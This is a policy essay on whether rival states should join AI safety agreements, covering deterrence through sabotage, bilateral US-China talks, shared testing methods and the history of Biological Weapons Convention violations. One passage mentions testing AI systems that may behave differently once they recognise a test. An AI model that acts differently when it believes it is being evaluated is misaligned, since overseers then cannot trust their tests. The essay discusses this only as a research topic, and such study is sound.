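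But democratic checks can be slow. The US National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk for more than a decade before Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed the programme in 2013. An appeals court ruled it unlawful two years later. Staff, press and courts all acted as the theory predicts, but detection after ten years would be too late to stop a secret AI project that needed only one year.

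Openness also does not stop a government from changing its mind. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. The American system worked as designed, since this was a public withdrawal and not a secret violation, but that distinction would probably not reassure an Iranian official much. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, attacks Amodei's picture of good democracies and bad autocracies on similar grounds, citing American military action against other countries.

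Political scientists have not found a simple link between democracy and compliance. In a 2000 study of commitments under International Monetary Fund rules, Beth Simmons found that governments with a strong rule of law kept their commitments more often, but that democracy by itself did not improve compliance. This fits Anthropic's argument about courts better than its argument about elections. Amodei concedes that safeguards are eroding in some democracies, and he ranks democracies with advanced AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors whose use of AI worries him.

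None of this describes the existing coalition. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies without competitive national elections, and both signed in San Francisco. India and Israel are electoral democracies, but both have nuclear weapons and have stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Helberg told Transport Topics that Washington had picked partners for reasons such as their chip companies and mineral reserves. Those criteria are sensible for a supply chain, but they give little indication of whether a government would keep a promise on AI safety.

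### Status and sanctions

An invitation to international talks can itself reward a government. Liz Truss opposed inviting China to the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park partly because she thought the Chinese government treated AI as a tool of state control, and she wanted Britain to work with its allies first. Rewarding a government this way is a greater concern when the state is under sanctions, because its leaders can use the invitation to show that their isolation is ending.

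North Korea is the best example of how a summit can weaken the case for maintaining pressure on a state. Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore in 2018, the first meeting between sitting leaders of the two countries. The summit did not lift any sanctions, and Kim kept his nuclear weapons, but within months China and Russia were calling on the Security Council to ease its sanctions. Putin's appearance beside Trump and Xi in Shenzhen may similarly weaken the case for pressure on Russia.

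These were publicized meetings of leaders. North Korea has belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1987, and hardly anyone thinks better of its government for it. A technical meeting on AI incidents would confer about as little prestige. The legitimacy argument is therefore a poor reason to refuse to exchange telephone numbers with sanctioned states' officials, though it is a good reason to keep their leaders off the stage at AI summits.

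Withholding a seat has a weak record as a way to pressure states. The other members of the G8 suspended Russia in 2014 over its seizure of Crimea. Russia still holds Crimea, and in 2022 it invaded the rest of Ukraine. One could reply that readmitting Russia would have been worse, because other governments would have concluded that they could seize territory and be excluded for only a few years.

### Fewer members, stricter rules

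The more governments that must approve an agreement, the closer its terms move to what the least willing of them will accept. Under a consensus rule, any one of them can block it. A small group of trusted states should be able to agree on more, and to share information its members would not show a rival, such as the details of a dangerous test.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in 2024, supports the case for starting with trusted states. Its mission statement describes its members as technical organisations, and they run joint tests, whereas some participants in the UN's dialogue found it abstract. Kenya was a founding member, which shows that a small group need not consist only of rich countries.

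Other small groups have done less. Under the G7's voluntary Hiroshima AI Process, AI developers report how they manage risks. Tanner and colleagues note that ministers updated the process in May 2026, but that the leaders' texts from that summer's summit did not mention it. The leaders did discuss sharing information about AI incidents, which is closer to a safety measure than anything announced in San Francisco.

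The theory's assumption that the rivals are the least willing members may not hold for AI safety rules. China signed the Paris declaration, which the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. Signing a voluntary text commits a state to little, so this does not prove that China would accept strict rules. But the American refusal means that a coalition led by the present American government would have its least willing member as its leader.

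### Admission on conditions

Proposals to start with trusted states usually expect the coalition to grow. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes one such plan. Democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to a growing number of countries in return for their support. The remaining adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing. In principle, a coalition that sets conditions on entry can admit rivals later without lowering its standards at the start.

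Missile export controls are a precedent for starting with trusted states. Seven Western and allied governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles and their parts. When Russia was selling rocket-engine technology to India, the United States imposed sanctions on the Russian space agency involved, offered Russia a share of the commercial satellite-launch market, and got it to cut back the sale in 1993. Russia joined the regime in 1995. China published export controls in 2002 that closely resembled the regime's list and applied for membership in 2004, but it is still outside because the United States and others doubted that it was enforcing those controls.

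A club can influence outsiders, at least when its members control something the outsiders want. This approach is less promising when a state meets many of the conditions for membership but still cannot join. For two decades, China has had little to gain from the missile group's approval. The Nuclear Suppliers Group took the opposite approach in the 1970s by including the Soviet Union as a founder, and Cold War rivals agreed there to limit their nuclear exports.

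An AI coalition would have plenty to offer. Pax Silica's founding text, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), refers to giving trusted partners access to "the full stack" of technology behind the AI economy. The group has grown quickly. Its first members included Israel, Japan and South Korea, and the United Arab Emirates and Qatar joined a month later, according to *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (Jewish Insider, 2026).

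The American framework's conditions have little to do with safety. In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the June declaration. The draft called membership "a commitment" and warned that countries joining China's rival framework would probably lose their place in the American one, according to ChinaTechNews's *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026). The warning was presumably aimed in part at Kazakhstan, which had just joined both. China's foreign ministry replied that every country had the right to choose its partners, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026).

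China could never meet a condition about staying out of its own organisation, though it could in theory meet one about testing models or securing them against theft. The scientists who met in Venice proposed a better condition, tying market access to compliance with safety standards, because any country could qualify by its conduct.

Market access already has some effect. A Chinese company that sells AI services in the European Union must follow EU law, although China had no part in writing it. That law does not cover models the company uses only in China, or military models. Denying access to chips has had mixed results. A Chinese-language commentary in Science and Technology Daily cites Associated Press reporting that American export controls have helped Chinese chipmakers grow and weakened Nvidia's position in China. The newspaper has an interest in saying so, but cutting off imports could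 plausibly protect Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition. China also has leverage through its control of rare earths, which chip and electronics makers need.

Russia, Iran and North Korea sell little AI abroad, so market access gives a coalition almost no leverage over them. The benefits they would want are mostly things that sanctions now deny them, and their governments' disputes with the West are about much more than AI. If the coalition plans to include them later, they could easily end up never joining.

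### Deterrence instead of agreement

Some strategists would rely less on promises. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that the great powers could restrain one another by threatening sabotage, without having to trust each other to keep an agreement. It calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to an AI system that would let it dominate the others, a rival could disrupt the project with a cyberattack or, as a last resort, strike its data centres. Each side would expect this and so would not try for dominance.

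According to Barnett and Scher, the threat works only if each state can see how far its rivals have got and can damage their projects in time. Security at the leading laboratories would therefore have to keep out terrorists but not foreign intelligence services. Training a frontier model currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide and fairly easy to disrupt. Barnett and Scher warn that this could change, for example if developers came to need far fewer chips.

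They rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. A nuclear missile launch is recognisable, but a sudden improvement in an AI system might not be visible from outside. A government could therefore strike too late, or misread the signs and strike a harmless project. An accident like the Australian one could set off retaliation.

Deterrence also does little to prevent carelessness. A state that trains a system it wrongly believes to be safe is not seeking dominance, and may see no reason to expect an attack. A threat can deter only if the other side understands it, so governments must tell each other what they would treat as a provocation. Barnett and Scher suggest looking for ways to move from mutual threats to a verified agreement. Rivals would have to join that agreement, and talks on avoiding accidental strikes would have to start before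 it.

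## The case for limited engagement, by subject and by stage

Rival governments can discuss accidental strikes without first deciding whether they belong in the same AI treaty, and supporters of limited engagement apply that reasoning more widely. Some would work with rivals only on subjects where each side has little to lose by sharing. Others would start with the United States and China and bring in more countries later. A government could also offer a sanctioned state something less than membership, such as observer status, contact between experts or a crisis line. Some proposals combine these approaches.

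### Safety in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would take precautions for its own security, whatever the other does, and the two would exchange information that helps both take better precautions. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, doubts that the two countries can make binding agreements at present.

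He also expects the talks to reduce fear, because governments that know nothing of each other's safeguards tend to assume the worst. An American official can't simply take a Chinese official's word that China tests for some danger, but a technical discussion will often reveal whether the Chinese side has thought hard about that danger.

This approach avoids cheating because neither side promises anything. But without promises, each government takes only the precautions it already wanted, so the approach cannot produce a burdensome restraint such as a pause in training.

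The previous official talks between the United States and China, held in Geneva in 2024, went badly. The United States brought technical experts, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted to discuss lifting export controls (Singer, 2026, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*). Singer thinks conditions have improved. Shanghai AI Lab has since developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's.

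*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a short agenda: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors by AI systems that could wreck critical infrastructure. It would leave out export controls, limits on open models and Chinese access to American models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to go further and aim for modest constraints on both countries' AI.

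China may not accept that agenda, since it omits chips, which its delegation raised in Geneva. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports two objections to keeping chips out of the safety talks. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the advisory firm DGA Group, argues that a strategy of sharper competition will make technical safety talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening controls in exchange for a safety pact. Sheehan rejects such a trade because he doubts a government would do safety work well if it did so only as a concession.

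Recent events don't settle the argument. Xi agreed to the pledge on military AI despite new American chip controls, but the technical session planned for November, the kind of contact Triolo was worried about, may not have taken place.

### Subjects in both countries' documents

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They read them in the original languages, sorted 430 passages by the risk or remedy discussed, and graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak.

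They found strong overlap between the two countries on the risks of unreliable systems and of users lacking information about how a system works. The countries also agreed strongly on using AI to improve safety and on consulting companies, academics and others. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, systems that fail in unusual conditions, and the difficulty of explaining what a model does. It was also moderate on remedies such as testing models, attacking them to find flaws, outside audits, registration and watermarks. Privacy was the only risk with weak overlap.

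The moderate category contains the subjects that matter most for severe risks, but China and the United States have approached some of them differently. A benchmark from a Chinese state think tank listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", a category concerned with what a model might say, which also covered gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 order on AI focused on how much easier a model would make it to build a weapon than the internet already does. A draft Chinese safety standard mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in 2024, but a later draft dropped the reference. There was firmer common ground on preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

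The study's candidate subjects for talks come from an earlier period. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and the American passages came largely from Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded. They also point out that talks may not do the most good where governments already agree. Two governments that both believe in consulting stakeholders, for example, have little to discuss on that subject.

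Their recommendations match subjects to different kinds of meeting. Officials would discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced models from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies would handle the reliability of commercial products, and unofficial dialogues would cover newer ideas, such as rules that apply above a certain amount of computing power.

### What a rival could learn from joint research

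The main security objection to working with a rival is that safety research may also help the rival build stronger AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed answer. Singer and Bengio are among its 22 authors, so the proposals for limited engagement come partly from the same circle.

They consider four ways joint research could backfire. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones. It could help a rival catch up with the leader. It could expose other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid that researchers examine to estimate the damage an AI cyberattack could do. A partner could also use its access to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They then rate each risk for four areas of research.

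| Area of research | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to confirm claims about AI systems, chips or data centres | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols: written procedures and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and research software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
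| Evaluations: methods for testing models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification is well suited to cooperation because it mostly concerns claims a developer has already made. A method for confirming how much computing power went into a training run doesn't help anyone train a better model. Members of the Open Skies Treaty similarly flew over one another's territory with certified cameras whose agreed resolution limited what they could see. The risks are higher for methods built into chips, since designing them could require detailed knowledge of the hardware. A partner might also plant a flaw that would later let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

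Protocols are the subject best suited to engagement because they record what everyone already knows. Countries can still use them for commercial advantage. China has sometimes used international telecoms standards against foreign companies in its market, though Bucknall and colleagues consider this the exception.

Infrastructure gets the worst rating, because a partner could use a shared computing cluster to build something harmful. But the category also includes testing software, which carries much less risk. The network of AI safety institutes has already used British and Singaporean testing software in a joint exercise. A government would do better to rate each project than to rely on the rating for its whole area.

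The ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements. They cover only the risks of cooperation, so a low rating doesn't show that a project is worth doing. Bucknall and colleagues also don't conclude that rivals should avoid the two riskier areas.

### Testing methods as an example

Suppose American and Chinese government testers want to know whether a new model would help an amateur produce a dangerous virus. They could run a "human uplift" study, giving one group of volunteers the model and another only the internet, then comparing how far each group gets on a safe substitute task. A fully joint study would share everything in the first column below.

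| What the two sides would share | What a rival could learn | A narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and model answers | Which steps specialists find hardest | Agree on the format and scoring, and write the tasks separately |
| Ways to get the best performance from the model | Techniques that also improve ordinary AI products | Agree on how much effort testers should make, and keep the techniques private |
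| Access to the model | Weaknesses to exploit later, or a chance to tamper | Each country tests its own models |
| Detailed results | How capable the other side's models are | Report only whether a model passed an agreed danger threshold |

The second row is a real problem because methods for drawing out or testing a model's abilities can also help developers improve them. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and Bucknall and colleagues note that developers have since built the instruction into some reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives a hostile developer a way to measure progress towards it.

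Advocates of limited engagement disagree slightly about what to share. Sheehan lists tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens among the most valuable things to share, yet biology is one of the fields where Bucknall and colleagues see the greatest danger of exposing secrets. Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organise "red teams", the testers who try to make a model misbehave, but not share specialist biological knowledge or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data.

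Sheehan's rule of thumb is that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, a country should probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, and a 2 percent gain in capability matters more when the race is close. The rule is still better than refusing to share anything that might slightly help a rival.

The two sides would still have plenty to discuss in a study with all four restrictions. They would have to decide how skilled the volunteers should be, how many they need, and how much extra success counts as dangerous. They could compare ways to check that a model hadn't seen the test questions during training. They could also discuss how to test systems that may behave differently once they recognise a test, a subject Sheehan suggested at a Brookings event in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical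 ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Because the Chinese benchmark focuses on forbidden content, even agreeing on what a biological test should measure would be useful.

Under these restrictions, the United States and China would each have to take the other's word that its models had stayed below the threshold. Secure computing environments might eventually let one country run private test questions on the other's model, and early trials suggest that they can keep test data secret. Until then, narrow cooperation can help both countries get better at testing, but it can't show either one that the other has acted on the results.

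### Whether the safe subjects matter

Critics can fairly say that this method favours unimportant subjects. Protocols carry little risk partly because they add little new knowledge, and two countries could exchange best practices every month while building systems that neither can control. Barnett and Scher, who favour a coordinated halt, call a world of light regulation and open competition "extremely unsafe", and safety in parallel would be compatible with that world. Sheehan accepts that his approach might not be enough.

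The objection is much weaker against verification. A halt would need ways to monitor chips and training, and governments could develop those tools together before they were willing to use them. Nuclear testing offers a precedent. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, and in 1990 a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests came into force. The experiment helped settle a technical dispute about measuring the explosions, though it did not create the political will for the treaty.

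Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could also agree on protocols that define an "AI incident" and specify who should receive which information about one. The channel that Trump and Xi announced in September has no such protocols, at least publicly. Some important commitments would not require sharing technical information. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), a survey of statements from both countries, quotes a 2023 call by IDAIS for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

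Rivals have also shared important safety technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. An AI safeguard that is hard to separate from the model would be harder to share.

### Two powers first

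Singer argues that the United States and China should build a foundation for everyone else. MacCarthy and Schonander imagine bilateral talks growing into a network of specialist officials from many countries. Starting with two countries has practical advantages, because Washington and Beijing control most of the relevant computing power and need only each other's consent. Trump opposes worldwide rules but has agreed to a bilateral channel, so a bilateral start may be the only kind the current US government will offer.

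A deal between two countries does not bind a third, but others may join it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in 1963, and more than a hundred governments signed within months. France and China refused, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also began with talks between the superpowers. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967, and other governments won changes before accepting the treaty, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament.

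The precedents suggest that an agreement between two powers can attract most countries but not the ones most determined to acquire the technology. For frontier AI, that weakness may be tolerable at first, because no outsider is as close to building a frontier model as China was to building its first bomb in 1963. It would become more serious as training became cheaper and more countries could build models that only two can build today.

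Some subjects need more countries from the start. Singer gives the example of physical security at biological laboratories, which exist all over the world. Monitoring advanced chips would probably require help from Taiwan, which makes most of them, and from the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them.

MacCarthy and Schonander, however, want even the wider network to stay "rigidly non-regulatory". Their plan would spread good practice to other countries without ever binding them or the original two. Bilateral talks would need a different second stage to lead to global rules.

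### Smaller roles for sanctioned states

Most of these proposals concern China. Russia, Iran and North Korea have less to contribute to joint research, so a partial role may suit them better than full membership or exclusion.

Observers can usually attend meetings and comment but not block decisions. China has been an observer at the Arctic Council since 2013 and can contribute to its working groups, but only the eight Arctic states decide. Russia could have a similar role in talks on defining AI incidents. Observers would still learn whatever is said in the meetings they attend, so the organisers would need to exclude them from any session on sensitive tests.

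Governments that consider themselves great powers may resent such a role. NATO gave Russia a voice without a veto in a joint council in 1997. Russia walked out two years later, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia over its objections. The arrangement failed when the two sides most needed to talk, although a veto would have taken away NATO's freedom to act.

Contact between experts attracts less attention. British and American scientists began working with North Korean colleagues in 2011 on Mount Paektu, a volcano on the Chinese border, and in 2016 the group published its findings about the molten rock beneath it. The volcano threatened people on both sides of the border, and the data had little military value. Research on detecting disease outbreaks might meet both conditions, but research on testing AI for cyberattacks would not. North Korean scientists work for the state, so their participation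 would also give other governments an indirect way to communicate with it.

Crisis channels require the least of their members. The United States and Russia agreed in October 2015 on a telephone line and flight-safety rules for their aircraft over Syria, while American sanctions over Crimea were in force. Russia announced in April 2017 that it was suspending the arrangement after an American missile strike on a Syrian air base, but the two militaries were soon using it again because both had aircraft over Syria every day. An AI crisis line might go unused for months, so its operators would need to test it regularly, as Washington and Moscow did every hour with their Cold War hotline.

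## Whether an unverified ban restrains a state that wants to cheat

People who want to begin with trusted states expect rivals to sign an AI agreement and ignore it whenever nobody can check. The Biological Weapons Convention is the best test of that fear, because it has banned biological weapons for half a century without inspectors. The Soviet Union (now Russia) was one of the treaty's three official custodians, along with the United States and Britain, and was breaking it on the day it took effect.

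### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. The United States also had a large programme until President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 that he was ending it. Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* reports that Soviet diplomats opposed this until 1971 and then settled the final text with the Americans.

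Soviet leaders were meanwhile planning a bigger and more modern programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places their decision between 1969 and 1971, so they seem to have negotiated the ban while preparing to break it. The Russian military archives are still closed, and Zilinskas relies largely on interviews with scientists from the programme's civilian half, who knew a lot about the laboratories but much less about the generals' reasoning.

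Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, was one of the programme's main advocates. Soviet biology had fallen behind the West's, and he wanted money for genetic engineering. He supposedly explained that the Communist Party's Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Military planners backed the programme because they tried to match any technology the Americans might use. Zilinskas also lists the good chance of keeping the programme secret as a reason. Inspectors would have reduced that chance.

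The Soviet government hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, which appeared to make civilian drugs but took orders from the Ministry of Defence. The programme had five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. It employed tens of thousands of people, according to Cross and Carus in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*. Its scientists turned 15 kinds of bacteria and viruses into weapons, including those that cause smallpox, plague and several livestock diseases. Many of the people Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed thought the target was China, because of its much larger population, though none had the clearance to see war plans.

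Nixon's decision did not reassure Soviet leaders. Journalists watched the Americans destroy their stockpile. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured a former weapons site that was becoming a cancer laboratory, but he complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet scientists that the American programme was continuing in secret. According to a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, as described in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), that false belief may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax.

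The lack of verification therefore did harm even though the United States was telling the truth, because it had no accepted way to prove this. Cross and Carus doubt that fear of an enemy's weapons is the main reason for such programmes. Ovchinnikov's role in the Soviet programme supports their doubt, since he would have wanted the money whether or not there was an enemy's weapon to fear.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

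In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. The authorities blamed meat from infected animals. American officials suspected a military microbiology site in the city, and in March 1980 they asked for an explanation under the treaty's Article V, which obliges members to consult one another about problems. The Soviet Union gave the same explanation again, and in 1988 it sent doctors to the United States to present it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon to give up germ weapons, was among the Western scientists who found the Soviet account plausible.

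The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples, which indicated that victims had breathed in the bacteria. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city. In a 1994 paper in *Science*, the team identified 77 cases, 66 of them fatal. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, and livestock had died in villages farther along the same line, a pattern that contaminated meat would not have produced.

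This evidence appeared 15 years later, when the Soviet Union no longer existed. The United States did better with a violation that its satellites could photograph. In 1983 American analysts spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke a 1972 treaty on missile defence. The United States warned that it would be "impossible to conclude any future agreements" on strategic arms until the Soviet Union corrected this, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to demolish the radar.

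### Defectors, an admission and some visits

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. American intelligence had badly underestimated it. Cross and Carus report that a former director of the US National Intelligence Council called this misjudgement the country's most significant intelligence failure of the Cold War.

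British and American leaders raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev and obtained a tour of four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The Soviet hosts denied doing weapons work, but the visitors saw equipment that suggested otherwise, such as a chamber for testing explosions. A second senior defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, gave the United States a fuller account in 1992.

That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, and he ordered an end to the programme. But the Ministry of Defence kept its own institutes running and kept their work secret, according to Zilinskas. In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain signed a joint statement that was supposed to settle the matter through visits to one another's sites. Western teams toured civilian sites in Russia in 1993 and 1994, and Russian experts toured sites in the West, including plants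 of the drug company Pfizer. But the three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military sites, which were under the most serious suspicion, and the visits stopped. After Vladimir Putin came to power at the end of 1999, Russian officials went back to claiming that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

The treaty did not stop the Soviet Union from running a weapons programme, but it made the weapons less useful. A government cannot deter an enemy with weapons it denies having, so Soviet leaders gave up deterrence when they chose secrecy. The ban also gave Britain and the United States a legal basis for demanding that the programme end, once they had evidence of it.

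### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, when the ceasefire terms after the Gulf War required it to. By then it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin. UN inspectors had far broader powers than an ordinary treaty grants, yet they searched for four years before Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological weapons agents. It admitted filling weapons with them only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the next month.

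South Africa had been a full member of the Biological Weapons Convention for six years when it began a secret chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, in 1981. The biological work was tiny compared with the Soviet programme and mostly involved poisons for killing opponents of apartheid. The public learned the details in 1998, at hearings of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission. Cross and Carus attribute the programme's end largely to the change of regime.

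The treaty's own procedures exposed neither country, just as they had failed to expose the Soviet Union.

### Four states under suspicion

The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) is the most recent full list of American suspicions and covers 2024. The department does not seem to have published an edition for 2026. It uses "violation" when it has determined that a state broke a treaty, and "compliance concern" when it has reason to suspect a breach but is uncertain about the facts or the law.

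| State | US finding on biological weapons | Main grounds given in public | The state's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Violation: has an offensive programme | Renovation of a Soviet-era military virus institute; secrecy about military sites | Denies it |
| North Korea | Violation: has an offensive programme | Ability to produce and genetically engineer germs; purchases of biological equipment | Denies it |
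| Iran | Concern: has not given up its intention to research such weapons | Toxin research and work at military-linked institutions | Denies it; says it has done some defensive studies |
| China | Concern: may not have complied | Military research on toxins; no evidence that it dismantled an earlier programme | Denies it; says it never had such weapons |

The findings on Iran and China are much weaker than the other two. The department thinks Iran could turn legitimate research into weapons on demand, but does not know whether its leaders have ordered anyone to keep that option open. It believes China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China joined the treaty in 1984, so if those dates are right, it violated the treaty for several years. Yet the department says only that it cannot tell whether China dismantled the programme.

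The State Department's findings have become harsher over time. In 2012 it said it was unclear whether Russia had met its obligations, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report*. The department's 2018 compliance report profiled only Russia under the biological treaty, and the 2019 edition added other countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019). The change may reflect new intelligence, but outsiders can't check. In 2020 the Federation of American Scientists complained in *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* that the department was offering little evidence.

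The case against Russia is the most convincing. The Soviet programme was real, outsiders have never seen inside the military institutes, and Russia now denies what Yeltsin admitted. Even so, NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* describes considerable uncertainty about how much of the old programme Russia has dismantled, and laboratory renovations alone prove little. The public evidence on North Korea mainly shows that it could make biological weapons.

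Intelligence agencies have also reported programmes that did not exist. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly over biological weapons that no longer existed. One of their main sources was an Iraqi defector who had invented a story about germ laboratories on trucks. Defectors exposed the Soviet programme, but a government that relies on them needs some way to check what they say.

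The State Department finds the United States fully compliant with the Biological Weapons Convention. But in September 2001, The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, and that the Pentagon planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. American officials called the work defensive, while some arms control experts thought the bomb broke the treaty's ban on delivery devices. If the State Department had found the same projects in Iran, it would almost certainly have listed them as a concern.

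### Accusations without a judge

A member that suspects another of cheating has two formal options. It can call a meeting of all the members under Article V, or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Members have held only two Article V meetings. At the first, in 1997, Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects on the island from an American aircraft, and the members could not agree on whether it had.

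Russia called the second meeting in 2022, a few months after it invaded Ukraine, and accused the United States of paying for biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States had funded laboratories there, under a programme first set up to secure dangerous materials left over from the Soviet Union, but it said they did public health work. The meeting ended that September without an agreed finding.

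Russia then made the first complaint under Article VI and asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. Only China joined Russia in voting for the investigation on 2 November. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. Cross and Carus think that world opinion, apart from Russia's allies, has rejected the charges.

Russia lost the Security Council vote because it fell short of the nine votes it needed, but even with nine, it would have faced three vetoes. The procedure therefore can't establish whether a permanent member is guilty.

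The accusation returned in June 2026, when Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, released files on American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, according to RFE/RL's *US Releases Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*. *US’ Biolab Network Used to Target Enemies Worldwide* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presented the release as confirmation of Russia's charges. *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, by the Irish fact-checker Raymond (2026), rejected Gabbard's presentation of the files. *What's really in the papers on Ukrainian "secret biolaboratories"* (Williams, 2026) reports that they contain no evidence of weapons work in Ukraine and that the laboratories had never been secret. A year earlier, the State Department had cited American openness about such support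 as a sign of good compliance.

North Korea has also answered suspicion with accusations. In September 2026 its foreign ministry objected to cooperation between the United States and South Korea against weapons of mass destruction. It accused the two countries of trying to start a nuclear and chemical conflict and warned that their cooperation could trigger a nuclear response (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea warns US-ROK WMD cooperation could trigger nuclear response*). An AI treaty that let members make accusations but gave nobody the power to investigate them could easily produce the same exchanges.

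### Why so few states built these weapons

Defenders of the treaty can point out that biological weapons never spread widely. Cross and Carus count only about two dozen countries with organised programmes since the start of the twentieth century, and never more than ten at once. The United States now accuses two states of having such a programme, and the number would still be historically low if Iran and China were added.

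Cross and Carus argue that states have held back mainly because armies have found biological weapons to be of little use. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Japan is the only country to have used biological weapons on a large scale, against China in the Second World War. France, Britain and the United States preferred to rely on nuclear weapons. In this view, governments readily agree to ban weapons that look useless, especially if doing so improves their standing.

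The timing supports their view. The United States and Britain gave up their programmes before the treaty existed, and the number of programmes peaked in the late 1970s, after it took effect. But they may underrate the weapons. In 1968 the United States tested a germ toxin in the Pacific and calculated that one aircraft could cover more than 2,000 square kilometres. Soviet leaders valued such weapons enough to employ tens of thousands of people in their programme.

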